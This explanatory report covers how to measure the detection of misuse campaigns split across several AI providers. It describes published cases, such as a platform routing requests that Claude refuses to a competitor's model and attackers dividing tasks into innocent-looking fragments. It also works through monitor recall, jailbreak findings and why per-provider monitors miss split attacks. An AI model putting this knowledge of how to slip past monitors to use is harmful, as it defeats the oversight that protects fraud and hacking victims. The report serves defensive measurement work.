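# Measuring the detection of attacks spread over several AI providers

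## How an attack comes to be spread over several AI providers

A split campaign is an attack, a fraud or a propaganda effort whose organisers use AI models from more than one source, so that no single company can see all of it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers run AI models on their own computers and sell access to customers, who use the models through a chat window or their own software. Nearly all customers want help with letters, code or homework, but a few want help breaking into networks, swindling strangers or running large numbers of fake social media accounts. Providers look for these few with automated filters and investigators, ban the ones they find, and publish reports on selected cases.

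An attacker can use more than one AI provider. Models differ in price, skill and what they refuse to do, and opening an account with a second provider takes minutes. Here, a campaign means all the activity by one attacker or group towards one harmful goal, wherever it takes place. A fragment is the part of a campaign that one provider can see. A split campaign is spread over two or more providers, or over one provider and a model that the attacker runs privately. People who ask how often providers catch attackers are usually asking about campaigns, but the records they could use to find out contain only fragments.

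### What each provider can see

Suppose a gang wants to collect donations for a charity that does not exist. One member asks provider A's model to draft a calendar for a fundraising drive. A second has provider B's model write the code for a donation page, and a third gets pictures of cheerful volunteers from provider C. The thank-you letters come from a model on the gang's own computer, so no company has a record of them. Provider A holds the customer's email address, payment record and network addresses, along with the requests and its model's answers. B and C hold the same kinds of record, perhaps under different names. None of the three providers learns that the charity is fake, that the pictures were used on the donation page, or that anybody donated.

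Honest charities make every one of these requests daily. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. The company's investigators therefore judge patterns of behaviour instead of isolated exchanges. That works as long as the pattern lies on OpenAI's own service, but in a split campaign another company holds part of the context.

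A provider also cannot see how its model's answers are used once the customer takes them elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The investigators write that they lose their view of an influence operation once it goes live, and then depend on open-source research, data from other platforms and public reporting. Account data can also be misleading, because some hackers in the report used access keys that they had stolen from Anthropic's customers, so their activity appeared under the customers' names.

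### Four ways to split a campaign

An attacker may give each provider a different stage of the work. Anthropic found a clear example in April 2026, when a China-based studio was running more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as real people. Claude, Anthropic's model, handled the conversations, which ran to about 2.36 million messages in two weeks and involved more than 4,700 personas and at least 25,000 people. A small model from another company suggested replies for the paid human workers mixed in among the personas, and an image-editing model made the profile pictures. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or the money-making.

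Often a provider can see that a user is preparing material for another AI service, but not which one. The Russia-origin operation that OpenAI calls "Stop News" used ChatGPT to write prompts for a video generator. Investigators found videos on TikTok that matched the prompts, but could not confirm which service had made them. A man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news had Claude write at least 1,500 image prompts. Claude could not make images at the time, and Anthropic infers that the prompts probably went to other companies' models. Occasionally the user names the other provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user who wrote propaganda about African politics, asked ChatGPT for image prompts for Google's Gemini, and then asked it to alter a picture that Gemini had apparently made.

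Other attackers move on after a ban or a refusal. In mid-October 2025, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was soon to become Japan's prime minister. According to OpenAI, the model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. Investigators then found hashtags and memes online that matched the report and did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official’s use of ChatGPT* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes the account as a journal that the operator used to track a network whose content came largely from other tools. OpenAI does not know who or what did the planning that its model refused to do. Such a case complicates the measurement of detection, because a provider can fairly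 record the refusal as a success even though the campaign went ahead.

Users can also switch providers for individual requests. Anthropic investigated an online platform that served dozens of life-science researchers, many of them virologists, in countries where the company offers no service. The platform's developers had arranged for a competitor's model to take the sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. This kind of arrangement could leave the strictest provider with only the most innocent-looking part of an attack. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days. Staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer that was harvesting other companies' model outputs to train its own, switched models manually. They gave up on Anthropic's best-protected public model and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they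 judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker.

Attackers can put the same task to several models and compare the answers. There is less published evidence for this. The best example is a French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic tracked in spring 2026, who went after 42 European targets and got into at least 14. Part of the hacktivist's software was built to vet findings from different AI models. This arrangement is probably the easiest to detect, because each provider has its own chance to recognise much the same activity, whereas in a campaign divided by stages each provider has one chance to recognise a different and smaller part.

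In the remaining pattern, attackers do part of the work outside any provider's systems. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model consists of, and anyone with enough hardware can then run such an open-weight model privately. Nobody monitors it unless the owner chooses to. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service, but the finished platform ran on local models on the service's premises. Anthropic banned the consultant and acknowledged that the ban had no effect on the deployed system. In another case from Anthropic, a Chinese defence researcher used Claude to build targeting software and connected the software to a private model on an internal network.

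Often the only evidence that attackers use private models is their own claim. The Chinese operator in the Takaichi case wrote that teams in one province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, but OpenAI could not confirm this. In 2025 OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing messages and malicious code, and that also researched how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not establish whether they went ahead, or with which model. Even if it had confirmed a switch to DeepSeek, it would still have been unclear whether any provider held a record, because DeepSeek both sells access to its models and publishes their weights. A stated preference for private models also does not show what people actually use. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two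 China-origin operations that wrote their posts with ChatGPT, although the wider Chinese strategy favours locally run Chinese models. The investigators say they cannot tell why.

A campaign can also be split between providers without the attacker's knowledge. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days without telling the customers. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, believed that Kimi was analysing camera footage of a person under surveillance, but the data had gone to Anthropic.

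### What the published cases prove

There is now strong evidence that attackers use several models. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was "increasingly" disrupting groups that appeared to do so, and matched one of its earlier cases, "A2Z", to an operation that Anthropic had exposed. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that investigators therefore get "just a glimpse" of how an attacker uses any one model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*. Four months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) repeated the finding and added that attackers may use different models at different points in their workflow.

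Some campaigns run largely through one provider. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its own service and spent the next ten days mapping it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude against about thirty companies and government agencies and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign. Because so much of the operation ran through Claude, investigators could follow it from reconnaissance to the sorting of stolen data and could notify affected organisations. No provider in the dating-app case had nearly as complete a view from its own conversations. Anthropic still acknowledges that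 "we only have visibility into Claude usage". If the group had given a second company's model some side task, Anthropic's records might have shown no trace of it.

Work missing from one provider's records is weak evidence that a campaign was split across providers, unless something in those records points to another model. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had used ChatGPT to write posts promoting a fake Israeli think tank. The think tank's articles, country reports and "sovereignty index" came from elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled, 34 were copies of real academics' work, and copying requires no AI.

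The fragment itself may contain lies. In October 2026 OpenAI described another Russian operation, run behind a sham research centre in Latin America. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* quotes the company as saying that the operation used AI mainly to write internal reports, and that not all the published material came from OpenAI's models. Some of these reports were boasts. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved, and OpenAI could not corroborate everything they claimed. An investigator who reconstructs a campaign from such reports will get parts of it wrong.

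These reports show that split campaigns exist, but not how common they are. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them as the most notable and novel. OpenAI counted more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024 but did not say how many of them used several models. Investigators favour novel cases, and using several models was novel, which would make splitting look more common than it is. But a provider usually learns of a second model only when the attacker mentions it or leaves some trace of it, and a careful attacker does neither, which would make splitting look rarer than it is. Nobody has measured either effect.

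### Recall, precision, base rate and ground truth

Measuring detection requires counting, and the counts fit in a small table. Suppose one provider has a million active accounts in a month, and 100 of them take part in attacks. A detector flags some accounts and not others.

| | Part of an attack | Not part of an attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 9,999 | 10,079 |
| No alarm | 20 | 989,901 | 989,921 |
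| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real attacks, here 80 of 10,079, or about 0.8%. The base rate is the share of all accounts that take part in attacks, here 0.01%. Ground truth is knowledge of which activity was part of an attack, obtained independently of the detector under test. Without it, nobody can sort accounts into the two middle columns. It may come from outside the provider, for instance from session logs that investigators recover from an attacker's machine.

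Precision is the first measure to suffer when attacking accounts are rare. The detector in the table wrongly flags only 1% of innocent accounts, but it still produces 125 false alarms for every real one. For half of its alarms to be real, it could flag no more than 80 innocent accounts, about one in 12,500. Precision also changes with the number of attacking accounts, even if the detector stays the same. If 10 accounts were attacking instead of 100, this detector's precision would drop to about 0.08%.

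The base rate is hard to estimate because attackers are so rare that a random sample contains few or none. Reviewers who examine 10,000 random accounts from the table should expect to find one attacker, and more than a third of the time they will find none. Recall is even harder to estimate because it depends on the 20 attackers the detector missed, who are scattered among 989,921 accounts without an alarm. A random check of 10,000 of those accounts finds no attackers about four times in five. Finding none is also weak evidence of high recall, because at the usual 95% confidence it is compatible with nearly 300 missed attackers, which would put recall at 21%.

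All of this assumes that reviewers can recognise an attacker, but they have the same fragment that the detector had. If they find only translations and website code in the 20 missed accounts and label them innocent, the provider will calculate a recall of 80 out of 80. Splitting an attack makes that mistake more likely because it leaves reviewers with less context.

Real counts have the same gap. Anthropic based a 2026 analysis of cyber misuse on 832 accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators had identified, and that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. If the bans were right, all 832 belong in the top left cell of the table, and the number for the cell beneath it is unknown. The number of accounts is also not the number of campaigns, since one campaign can use many accounts. The fake-news producer in Bangladesh used 29 by himself.

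## Stating what was detected, and out of what total

Recall is a fraction, so whoever reports it has to choose what counts as a detection and what total to divide by. In the example of a million accounts, the detector caught 80 of 100 attackers. Both choices looked simple there because an alarm on an account counted as a detection and the example supplied the total. For a campaign split over several providers, neither choice is settled, and different choices can change the recall from 0% to 100% for the same events.

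### Levels of detection

At the lowest level, an automated filter flags a single request. A provider may also ban an account, for whatever reason. It may recognise its fragment as part of an attack, which means someone there has understood what the account holders were doing. Several providers may link their fragments. Any of these can happen early enough to prevent harm or too late.

Suppose the gang with the fake charity has ten accounts: five at provider A, three at B and two at C. Over six weeks its members send 400 requests, and A's filter flags 12 of them. On day 10, B bans the gang's three accounts because the gang paid with a stolen card, but nobody at B asks what the accounts were for. The donation page opens on day 15, takes in $40,000 and closes on day 30. On day 34, an investigator at A reads the flagged requests, works out that the charity is fake and bans all five accounts.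 A then sends the other providers an email address the gang used. On day 45, B finds the address in its old records and links its three banned accounts to the fraud. C finds no match because the gang signed up there with a different address.

| What counts as a detection | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A filter flags the request | 12 of 400 requests | 3% |
| A provider bans the account | 8 of 10 accounts | 80% |
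| A provider recognises its fragment without outside help | 1 of 3 fragments | 33% |
| Providers link the fragment to another | 2 of 3 fragments | 67% |
| At least one provider recognises the campaign | 1 of 1 campaign | 100% |
| A provider recognises the campaign before the money is gone | 0 of 1 campaign | 0% |

Only the last two rows count campaigns, and their results are opposite. The 100% is overall recall, the share of all campaigns that at least one provider recognises, regardless of date. The 80% for accounts includes three that B banned over a stolen card. The 3% for requests is low mainly because the gang's 400 requests include pictures of cheerful volunteers, which a good filter would not flag. If a reviewer counted only the 16 requests that looked suspicious by themselves, the same 12 flags would give a rate of 75%.

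Each provider's own recall for fraud campaigns would be different again. A caught the one campaign on its list, so its within-provider recall is 100%. C has none on its list, so the campaign it missed does not lower its recall. The same is true of B until day 45, when it discovers a fraud it had failed to recognise and its recall falls, even though it now knows more. A provider that advertises its recall therefore has a reason not to look for campaigns it missed.

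Researchers who test detectors on prepared attacks face the same choices. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) includes 26 attacks, each spread over several sessions with an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools. One detector checked each session separately and caught 14 of the attacks. Another read the whole log at once and caught 13. If an attack counts as detected when either detector flagged it, the total is 19 of 26, or 73%. A provider could reasonably run both detectors and report the combined figure, but it would then also have to count the false alarms from both.

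Some detectors cannot reach the higher levels. According to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), standard monitors score one transcript at a time, so they cannot identify misuse that an attacker has spread over many accounts. The paper describes a case where Anthropic pieced together the evidence from separate sessions, but only later. It argues that a monitor must catch misuse in real time or the attack will succeed. That is true of a data theft that takes an afternoon, but a romance scam can run for months, and catching it halfway still saves some of the victim's money.

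"In time" therefore needs a definition of its own. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, offer one for AI agents. In each recorded attack they mark the point at which the agent first commits to something harmful and the point at which it carries out the attacker's goal. In one example the first point is message 25 and the second is message 68. A monitor's first flag is early if it comes before this window, timed if it falls inside and late if it comes afterwards. Ordinary recall is the sum of the three:

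recall = share flagged early + share flagged in the window + share flagged late

The most relevant attacks here are harmful tasks that a user has divided into innocent-looking requests. Pramod and colleagues let each monitor flag up to 10% of innocent transcripts. Most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the divided attacks, but only 14% to 50% of the attacks were first flagged inside the window. One monitor that read the whole conversation had a recall of 95.6% but placed its first flag inside the window in only 16.6% of attacks, even at the best alarm threshold for this measure.

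Almost the entire gap came from early flags, so these results don't prove that monitors react too late. A provider that acted on an early flag would prevent the harm, but it might have little to justify acting. The researchers inspected 21 early flags and found that they often fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and in one case nothing harmful had happened. The allowed false-alarm rate is also generous, at ten times that of the detector in the million-account example.

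In real cases, lateness is the more obvious problem. Providers often write that they "disrupted" an operation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page explains that this means banning the accounts involved to cut off access to Claude. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described disrupting several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of their breaches had gone from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another, the affiliates had taken more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. For about three weeks, they also used an AI access key stolen from one victim to attack other organisations. Anthropic's detection of these fragments was a real success at that level, but it came too late for the companies that had already lost their data, and nobody can count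 the later victims the bans may have spared.

### Where the list of real attacks comes from

The denominator of the detection rate is the number of known attacks. A provider can get its list of known attacks from its own detectors, a benchmark, its red team (staff who attack the system to test it) or tips from outsiders.

**Cases that the provider's own detectors found** exclude every attack those detectors missed, so a detector tested on its own catches will score 100%, however bad it is. This bias is harder to notice when a provider tests a new detector on the catches of an old one. Suppose that 100 accounts are attacking and the old detector found 80 of them. The new one flags 76 of those 80 but only 4 of the 20 that the old one missed. Its true recall is 80%, the same as the old detector's, but on the provider's list it scores 76 out of 80, or 95%. Detectors that look for similar things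 will tend to produce this result.

Further selection can make the list even less representative. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's study of cyber misuse, covers 832 of the accounts that the company investigated and banned. It includes only those with enough detail to match against a public catalogue of hacking techniques. Splitting a campaign produces fragments with only a few harmless-looking requests, which would probably not have qualified. The list also changes when the detectors change. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

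Anthropic says that it learns of suspicious activity from its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. If a provider's case files record which source came first, an analyst can set aside the cases that began with the detection tools and test the tools on the rest, which makes the test less circular.

A benchmark is useful because its makers know which transcripts are attacks. However, it cannot contain attacks they did not think of, and it rarely contains evidence from outside a conversation, such as payment records or a dozen accounts opened on the same day. Pramod and colleagues started from 582 harmful tasks, each already divided into three to thirteen requests. A single open-weight model wrote all of the agent's replies and invented all of its tool results. The researchers say that a good score suggests a monitor will catch unintentional breaches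 of policy, but is no evidence that it will catch an adversary who is trying to avoid it. They expect benchmark results to overstate safety in the real world.

Split campaigns give another reason to expect an overstatement. Each of these transcripts contains the whole attack for a monitor to read, and no provider in the charity example had such a transcript. However, not every test set is easier than reality. Some companies deliberately fill theirs with borderline cases, and a detector may do worse on those than on ordinary crude attacks.

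Attacks by the provider's red team are limited to what the team can imagine, has time for and may lawfully do, which rules out, for example, defrauding real donors for six weeks. A team testing one company's safeguards also has little reason to do half the work on a competitor's model, so its tests probably include few attacks split across providers.

The bias can go either way. Red teams often know far more about the safeguards than an outsider could, which makes their attacks harder to catch and lowers recall. But the provider then repairs the weaknesses they find, and if it repeats the same tests, recall rises. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models, describes an automated search that found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past safeguards on many different prohibited requests. The jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of a set of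 hacking tasks before repairs and on none of them afterward.

That result is good evidence that the repair worked, but weak evidence about the next attack. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of work on the same models, often within hours, and expected to find more. They could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, which real attackers can't. OpenAI reports a similar pattern in the system card for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Previously known cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working attacks on its benchmark, but searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks. A recall figure based only on the old list would not have reflected these new jailbreaks.

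An AI provider may first learn of an attacker from a messaging service, a victim, a security company or another AI provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for fake investments, romance scams, gambling offers and impersonation of the police. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. Scammers have to contact their targets, so a messaging service has a chance to see them. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack but never carries it out may leave nothing for an outsider to notice, and such cases seldom enter the list.

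Of the four sources, only tips regularly bring in real attacks that the provider's detectors missed, but they are a biased sample. If a provider stops an attacker at the first request, there may be no victim and no tip, so some of its best successes are left out of the total and recall looks too low. Outsiders probably notice large or careless operations most often, and if those are also easy for the provider to detect, recall looks too high. Nobody has established which effect is larger. A provider that uses tips as a test set also needs to check whether its detector raised an alarm before the tip arrived. Otherwise it may credit the detector with finding an attack that an outsider such as WhatsApp found.

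### Reading the providers' published figures

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 for the first half of 2025, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million for the second half. By July 2026, Anthropic was reporting 11.4 million for the first half of that year, more than sixteen times the number for the first half of 2025.

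These numbers measure enforcement activity. They count accounts banned for reasons that include harmful use, breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported countries. The company's August 2025 explanation mentioned only its usage policy. Later editions add the other rules, but it is unclear whether the count now includes more kinds of ban. The increase could come from more customers, more abuse, better detection or stricter enforcement. Without an estimate of how many attackers there were, it is impossible to say whether recall rose or fell.

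A provider could ban many of the accounts in a campaign without noticing the campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how Moonshot used hundreds of fraudulent accounts to harvest Claude's answers for training its own models. The accounts were of different types, which made it harder for Anthropic to recognise them as a coordinated operation.

Appeals are a poor measure of false alarms. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be well above 0.4%, because there were only about 35 appeals for every 1,000 bans and an innocent user may simply switch to another provider. The share is unlikely to be as high as 11% if people who think their ban was a mistake are more likely to appeal. Even a perfect count of mistaken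 bans would give only precision, not recall.

OpenAI's count of more than 40 networks comes closer to counting campaigns. OpenAI wrote that it had "disrupted and reported" these networks, so the count may leave out cases that investigators closed without publishing. In each case, somebody recognised a fragment of a campaign and banned accounts, but the wider campaign may have continued. Forty is a useful minimum for the number of fragments recognised, but it can't be converted into a detection rate because no total has been published.

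OpenAI publishes a measure that it calls recall, which is the share of high-risk examples in a test set that its monitoring system flagged. For the system that checks conversations with the GPT-5.6 models, it reported 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. The second figure does not mean that the company catches four out of five hackers. The test set combines borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by the company's investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour that had not turned up in real use. Subject experts and employees checked the examples.

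Such a mixture is sensible for testing whether a monitor has become worse, but the measured recall depends on the proportions. A monitor that catches 95% of synthetic examples and 50% of attacks reported by outsiders would have a recall of 86% if four fifths of the test set were synthetic, but 59% if only one fifth were. OpenAI gives neither the proportions nor the number of examples, and does not say how its staff first found the real conversations. If an earlier monitor had flagged them, the test is partly circular and the measured recall is too high. But OpenAI also chose challenging cases, which would make the measured recall too low for ordinary misuse.

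In cybersecurity, recall was 74.9% for users' prompts, 79.8% for the model's answers and 80.6% overall. If all three figures come from the same examples and a flag at either point counts overall, checking the prompts added only 0.8 percentage points to the recall from checking the answers, so the two checks mostly missed the same cases. When several layers of monitoring miss the same cases, they give much less protection together than their separate scores suggest.

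The figure for examples also can't be converted into a figure for attackers by simple arithmetic. If an attacker made three high-risk requests and the monitor's mistakes were independent, an 80.6% chance of catching each request would give a 99% chance of catching at least one. But if all of an attacker's high-risk requests went to another provider, OpenAI's traffic would contain nothing for this monitor to catch. OpenAI has separate systems that look for patterns across conversations, but the recall figures are for the monitor that checks individual conversations.

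A refusal rate is different from a detection rate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the earlier family. This is a large improvement in the model's behaviour, but a model can refuse a request without anyone identifying the person who made it, and the campaign may go ahead anyway, as it did in the Takaichi case.

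A test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is easier to interpret because it includes harmless requests. OpenAI reports that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 66.2% and 99%. Astra therefore refused considerably more of the harmful requests but also nearly five times as many benign ones, which the rise from 66.2% to 82.9% alone would not show. OpenAI gives recall figures for its monitor but does not say how often the monitor flags harmless requests.

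### Questions to ask about a recall figure

Anyone who quotes a recall figure should be able to answer these questions:

1. What had to happen before an attack counted as detected? A flag that no human read is a different achievement from a finding that the user was running a fraud.
2. What counted as one attack: a request, a transcript, an account, a fragment or a whole campaign? If the top and bottom of the fraction use different units, the figure is meaningless.
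3. Who first discovered each attack on the list, and had the detector under test, or an earlier version of it, already played a part?
4. Did anybody use the same attacks to build, tune or repair the detector?
5. How many attacks were on the list? Catching 14 of 26 gives a recall of 54%, but with so few attacks the 95% confidence range runs from about 35% to 71%.
6. How many innocent users did the detector flag at the same setting, and how common are attackers in the traffic where it will run?
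7. How long after the first harm did the detection come, and would acting on it have stopped anything?
8. On what date did the counting stop? In the charity example, B had no missed fraud on its list on day 44 and one on day 45.
9. Which fragments of split campaigns were on the list, and how did anyone know that they belonged to an attack? If there were none, the figure is at most within-provider recall, and even a random audit of the provider's unflagged accounts could do no more than narrow the range of possible values for overall recall.

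## Measuring how much recall falls when a known attack is split

A provider whose list of attacks contains no split campaigns can create some from whole attacks. Its analysts take an attack that their detector catches, divide the record as though several companies had each received a part, and run the detector on each part separately. This split-record test requires no new attack and no cooperation from other companies. It gives a first estimate of how much the provider's recall depends on seeing the whole attack, but it can't measure how often real attackers divide their work.

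### Dividing a record

The analysts first freeze the detector and its alarm threshold. If they retuned it for short records, they would be testing a different detector.

Next they choose how to split the attack. Splitting by stage would put the fake charity's fundraising calendar in one part, its donation page in another and its pictures in a third. Splitting by date imitates an attacker who moves to another provider after a ban. Random splits are the easiest to repeat but probably the least like real campaigns. Recall can fall by a different amount for each kind of split, so an average over all of them means little.

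Each part then has to resemble what a separate company would hold. Provider B's model would not have read the gang's conversation with provider A, so the analysts must remove those messages from B's part, along with any answers that refer to them. They must also stop the detector from matching accounts across parts. They can keep evidence that each company would have had anyway, such as a stolen payment card.

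The most useful score is the share of campaigns in which the detector flags at least one part. This corresponds to overall recall for split campaigns if all the companies run this same detector. The analysts should also pool the flags from all the parts and score each campaign again, to measure how much of the lost recall perfect linkage would recover. They need to run harmless accounts through the same procedure to measure how many false alarms each setting produces.

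If the test includes only attacks that the detector caught from the whole record, the result is the share of those attacks that it still catches after the split. That share is higher than recall because it leaves out attacks that the detector misses even with the whole record. Adding attacks that outsiders reported lowers the result but makes the test more informative.

A provider that splits 40 campaigns in a hundred different ways still has a sample of only 40. If 12 of them are still detected after a given split, the survival rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%.

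### The arithmetic for a campaign of twelve steps

Suppose that a campaign has 12 steps, that a detector flags each step with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and that three flags raise an alarm. The detector misses the campaign only if it flags no steps, one step or two steps:

recall on the whole campaign = 1 − 0.7¹² − 12 × 0.3 × 0.7¹¹ − 66 × 0.3² × 0.7¹⁰ = 1 − 0.014 − 0.071 − 0.168 = 0.747

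So it catches about 75% of such campaigns. Now suppose that three providers run this detector and each receives four of the steps. A provider needs flags on three of its four steps, or on all four:

one provider's recall = 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴ = 0.084

recall of at least one provider = 1 − (1 − 0.084)³ = 0.231

Each provider catches the campaign about 8% of the time, and at least one of the three catches it about 23% of the time. The requests are as suspicious as before, and the three detectors together still produce 3.6 flags on average. But the flags are divided among the providers, and usually no single provider has enough to detect the campaign. If the providers pooled their flags and knew that they belonged together, recall would return to 75%.

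A provider that had tested only the campaigns it caught before they were split would have found that it still caught 31% of them afterward (0.231 divided by 0.747). That is the correct share of detections that remain after splitting, but it overstates recall across all campaigns, which is 0.231.

One remedy is to raise the alarm at fewer flags. The number of false alarms this adds depends on how often the detector flags harmless requests. For the table, we assume that it flags 1% of them and that a harmless account also makes four requests.

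| Flags needed for an alarm | One provider's recall | Recall of at least one of three providers | Alarms per million harmless accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 23% | 4 |
| 2 | 35% | 72% | 592 |
| 1 | 76% | 99% | 39,404 |

If each provider raises an alarm at the first flag, at least one provider almost always catches the campaign, but so many alarms are false that few investigators could use them. A harmless account has a 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%, chance of raising an alarm. A provider with a million harmless accounts and 100 fragments of attacks would get 76 real alarms and more than 39,000 false ones, or over 500 false alarms for each real one.

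The two-flag rule's recall of 72% is nearly as good as pooling's, but its false-alarm rate of 592 in a million assumes that customers stop after four requests. A harmless customer who makes 100 requests has a 26% chance of collecting at least two flags, so the provider would have to count flags per week or per hundred requests. Pooling also raises fewer false alarms. Among harmless customers who make four requests at each of the three providers, a pooled three-flag rule would raise an alarm on about 206 in a million, compared with about 1,775 in a million who would set off at least one alarm if each provider applied its own two-flag rule.

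### Unequal steps and correlated flags

Real steps differ a great deal in how suspicious they look. If four conspicuous steps out of the 12 each have a 0.8 chance of being flagged and the other eight each have a 0.05 chance, the average is still 0.3, and the detector now catches 87% of whole campaigns. When a campaign is split, each of the three providers gets four steps and uses the same detector. If all four conspicuous steps go to the same provider, 82% of the split campaigns are caught by at least one provider. If one provider gets two of them and the other two providers get one each, 7% are caught.

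The choice of cut matters a lot because the developers of the virologists' platform divided their requests by sensitivity, and random cuts seldom produce a split like that.

Recall also depends on how evenly the steps are split. If one provider receives 10 of the 12 equally suspicious steps from the original example and two others receive one each, the first provider still catches the campaign 62% of the time. Attackers who do most of their work with one provider and only a side task with another may therefore lower recall very little.

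Recall falls less when flags are correlated, but often because the detector already missed most of the careful attackers before the split. Suppose that half of all attackers are crude, so that the detector flags each of their steps with probability 0.55, and that half are careful, with a probability of 0.05. The average is again 0.3. The detector catches 51% of whole campaigns, and after an even split at least one provider detects the attack in 39% of campaigns. Recall therefore falls by 12 percentage points, compared with 52 in the original example. But nearly all the detections are of crude attackers, for whom recall falls from 99% to 77%. For careful attackers it falls from 2% to 0.1%, and pooling the flags would only bring it back to 2%.

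A small fall in a split-record test can therefore mean that the detector is good with fragments, or that it catches only attackers who don't try to hide. The analysts can check which by counting the flags in each whole campaign. For 12 steps, the variance of that count would be about 2.5 if flags were independent, but it is about 10.8 in the mixture of crude and careful attackers. The check works only if the sample includes campaigns that the detector missed, since those include most of the careful attackers' campaigns.

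### Laboratory comparisons of whole and partial records

Researchers have run experiments similar to the split-record test, in which they vary how much of an attack a detector sees. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how recall changes with that amount in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*. They took harmful and harmless tasks already divided into innocent-looking questions. They gave a language model one question from a task, along with one, three or five others from the same task, and had it judge whether the task was harmful. With Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, as the judge, recall was 41% with one additional question, 63% with three and 77% with five. Precision rose slightly, from 91% to 94%, so the judge was not simply calling more tasks harmful. Three other judges showed the same pattern.

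In that experiment, the researchers knew which questions belonged together, which a provider would not know unless the attacker used one account or left some other link. Liao and colleagues therefore built a search tool to find questions with the same hidden purpose. When it supplied the five companions, recall was 74%, almost as good as with perfect linkage. A harder test hid the questions among 50,000 real user messages and added decoys with similar wording. For harmful questions, the top search result came from the right task only 51% to 62% of the time, depending on the search tool. All of these searches cover only one provider's store of old messages, and Liao and colleagues say that fragmented identities across providers would leave gaps.

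The October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues allows a simpler comparison, between a monitor that reads only the AI agent's current message and one that also reads the whole conversation before it. At a false-alarm rate of up to 10%, the monitor with the whole conversation caught 94.3% of the split attacks, and the one with only the current message caught 78.4%. Without the earlier conversation, misses rose from about one attack in 17 to more than one in five.

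The first monitor gets a new chance to flag the attack at every message, so it resembles the one-flag rule in the arithmetic above. It may also have an advantage that it would lose in a real split, because the model that wrote the agent's messages had read everything earlier in the conversation. A single message can therefore contain traces of steps that another provider would have handled. A real split would probably lower recall further. The benchmark did not test several providers, or even several accounts. Its divided tasks come from the same published collection that Liao and colleagues used, so the two results do not confirm each other independently.

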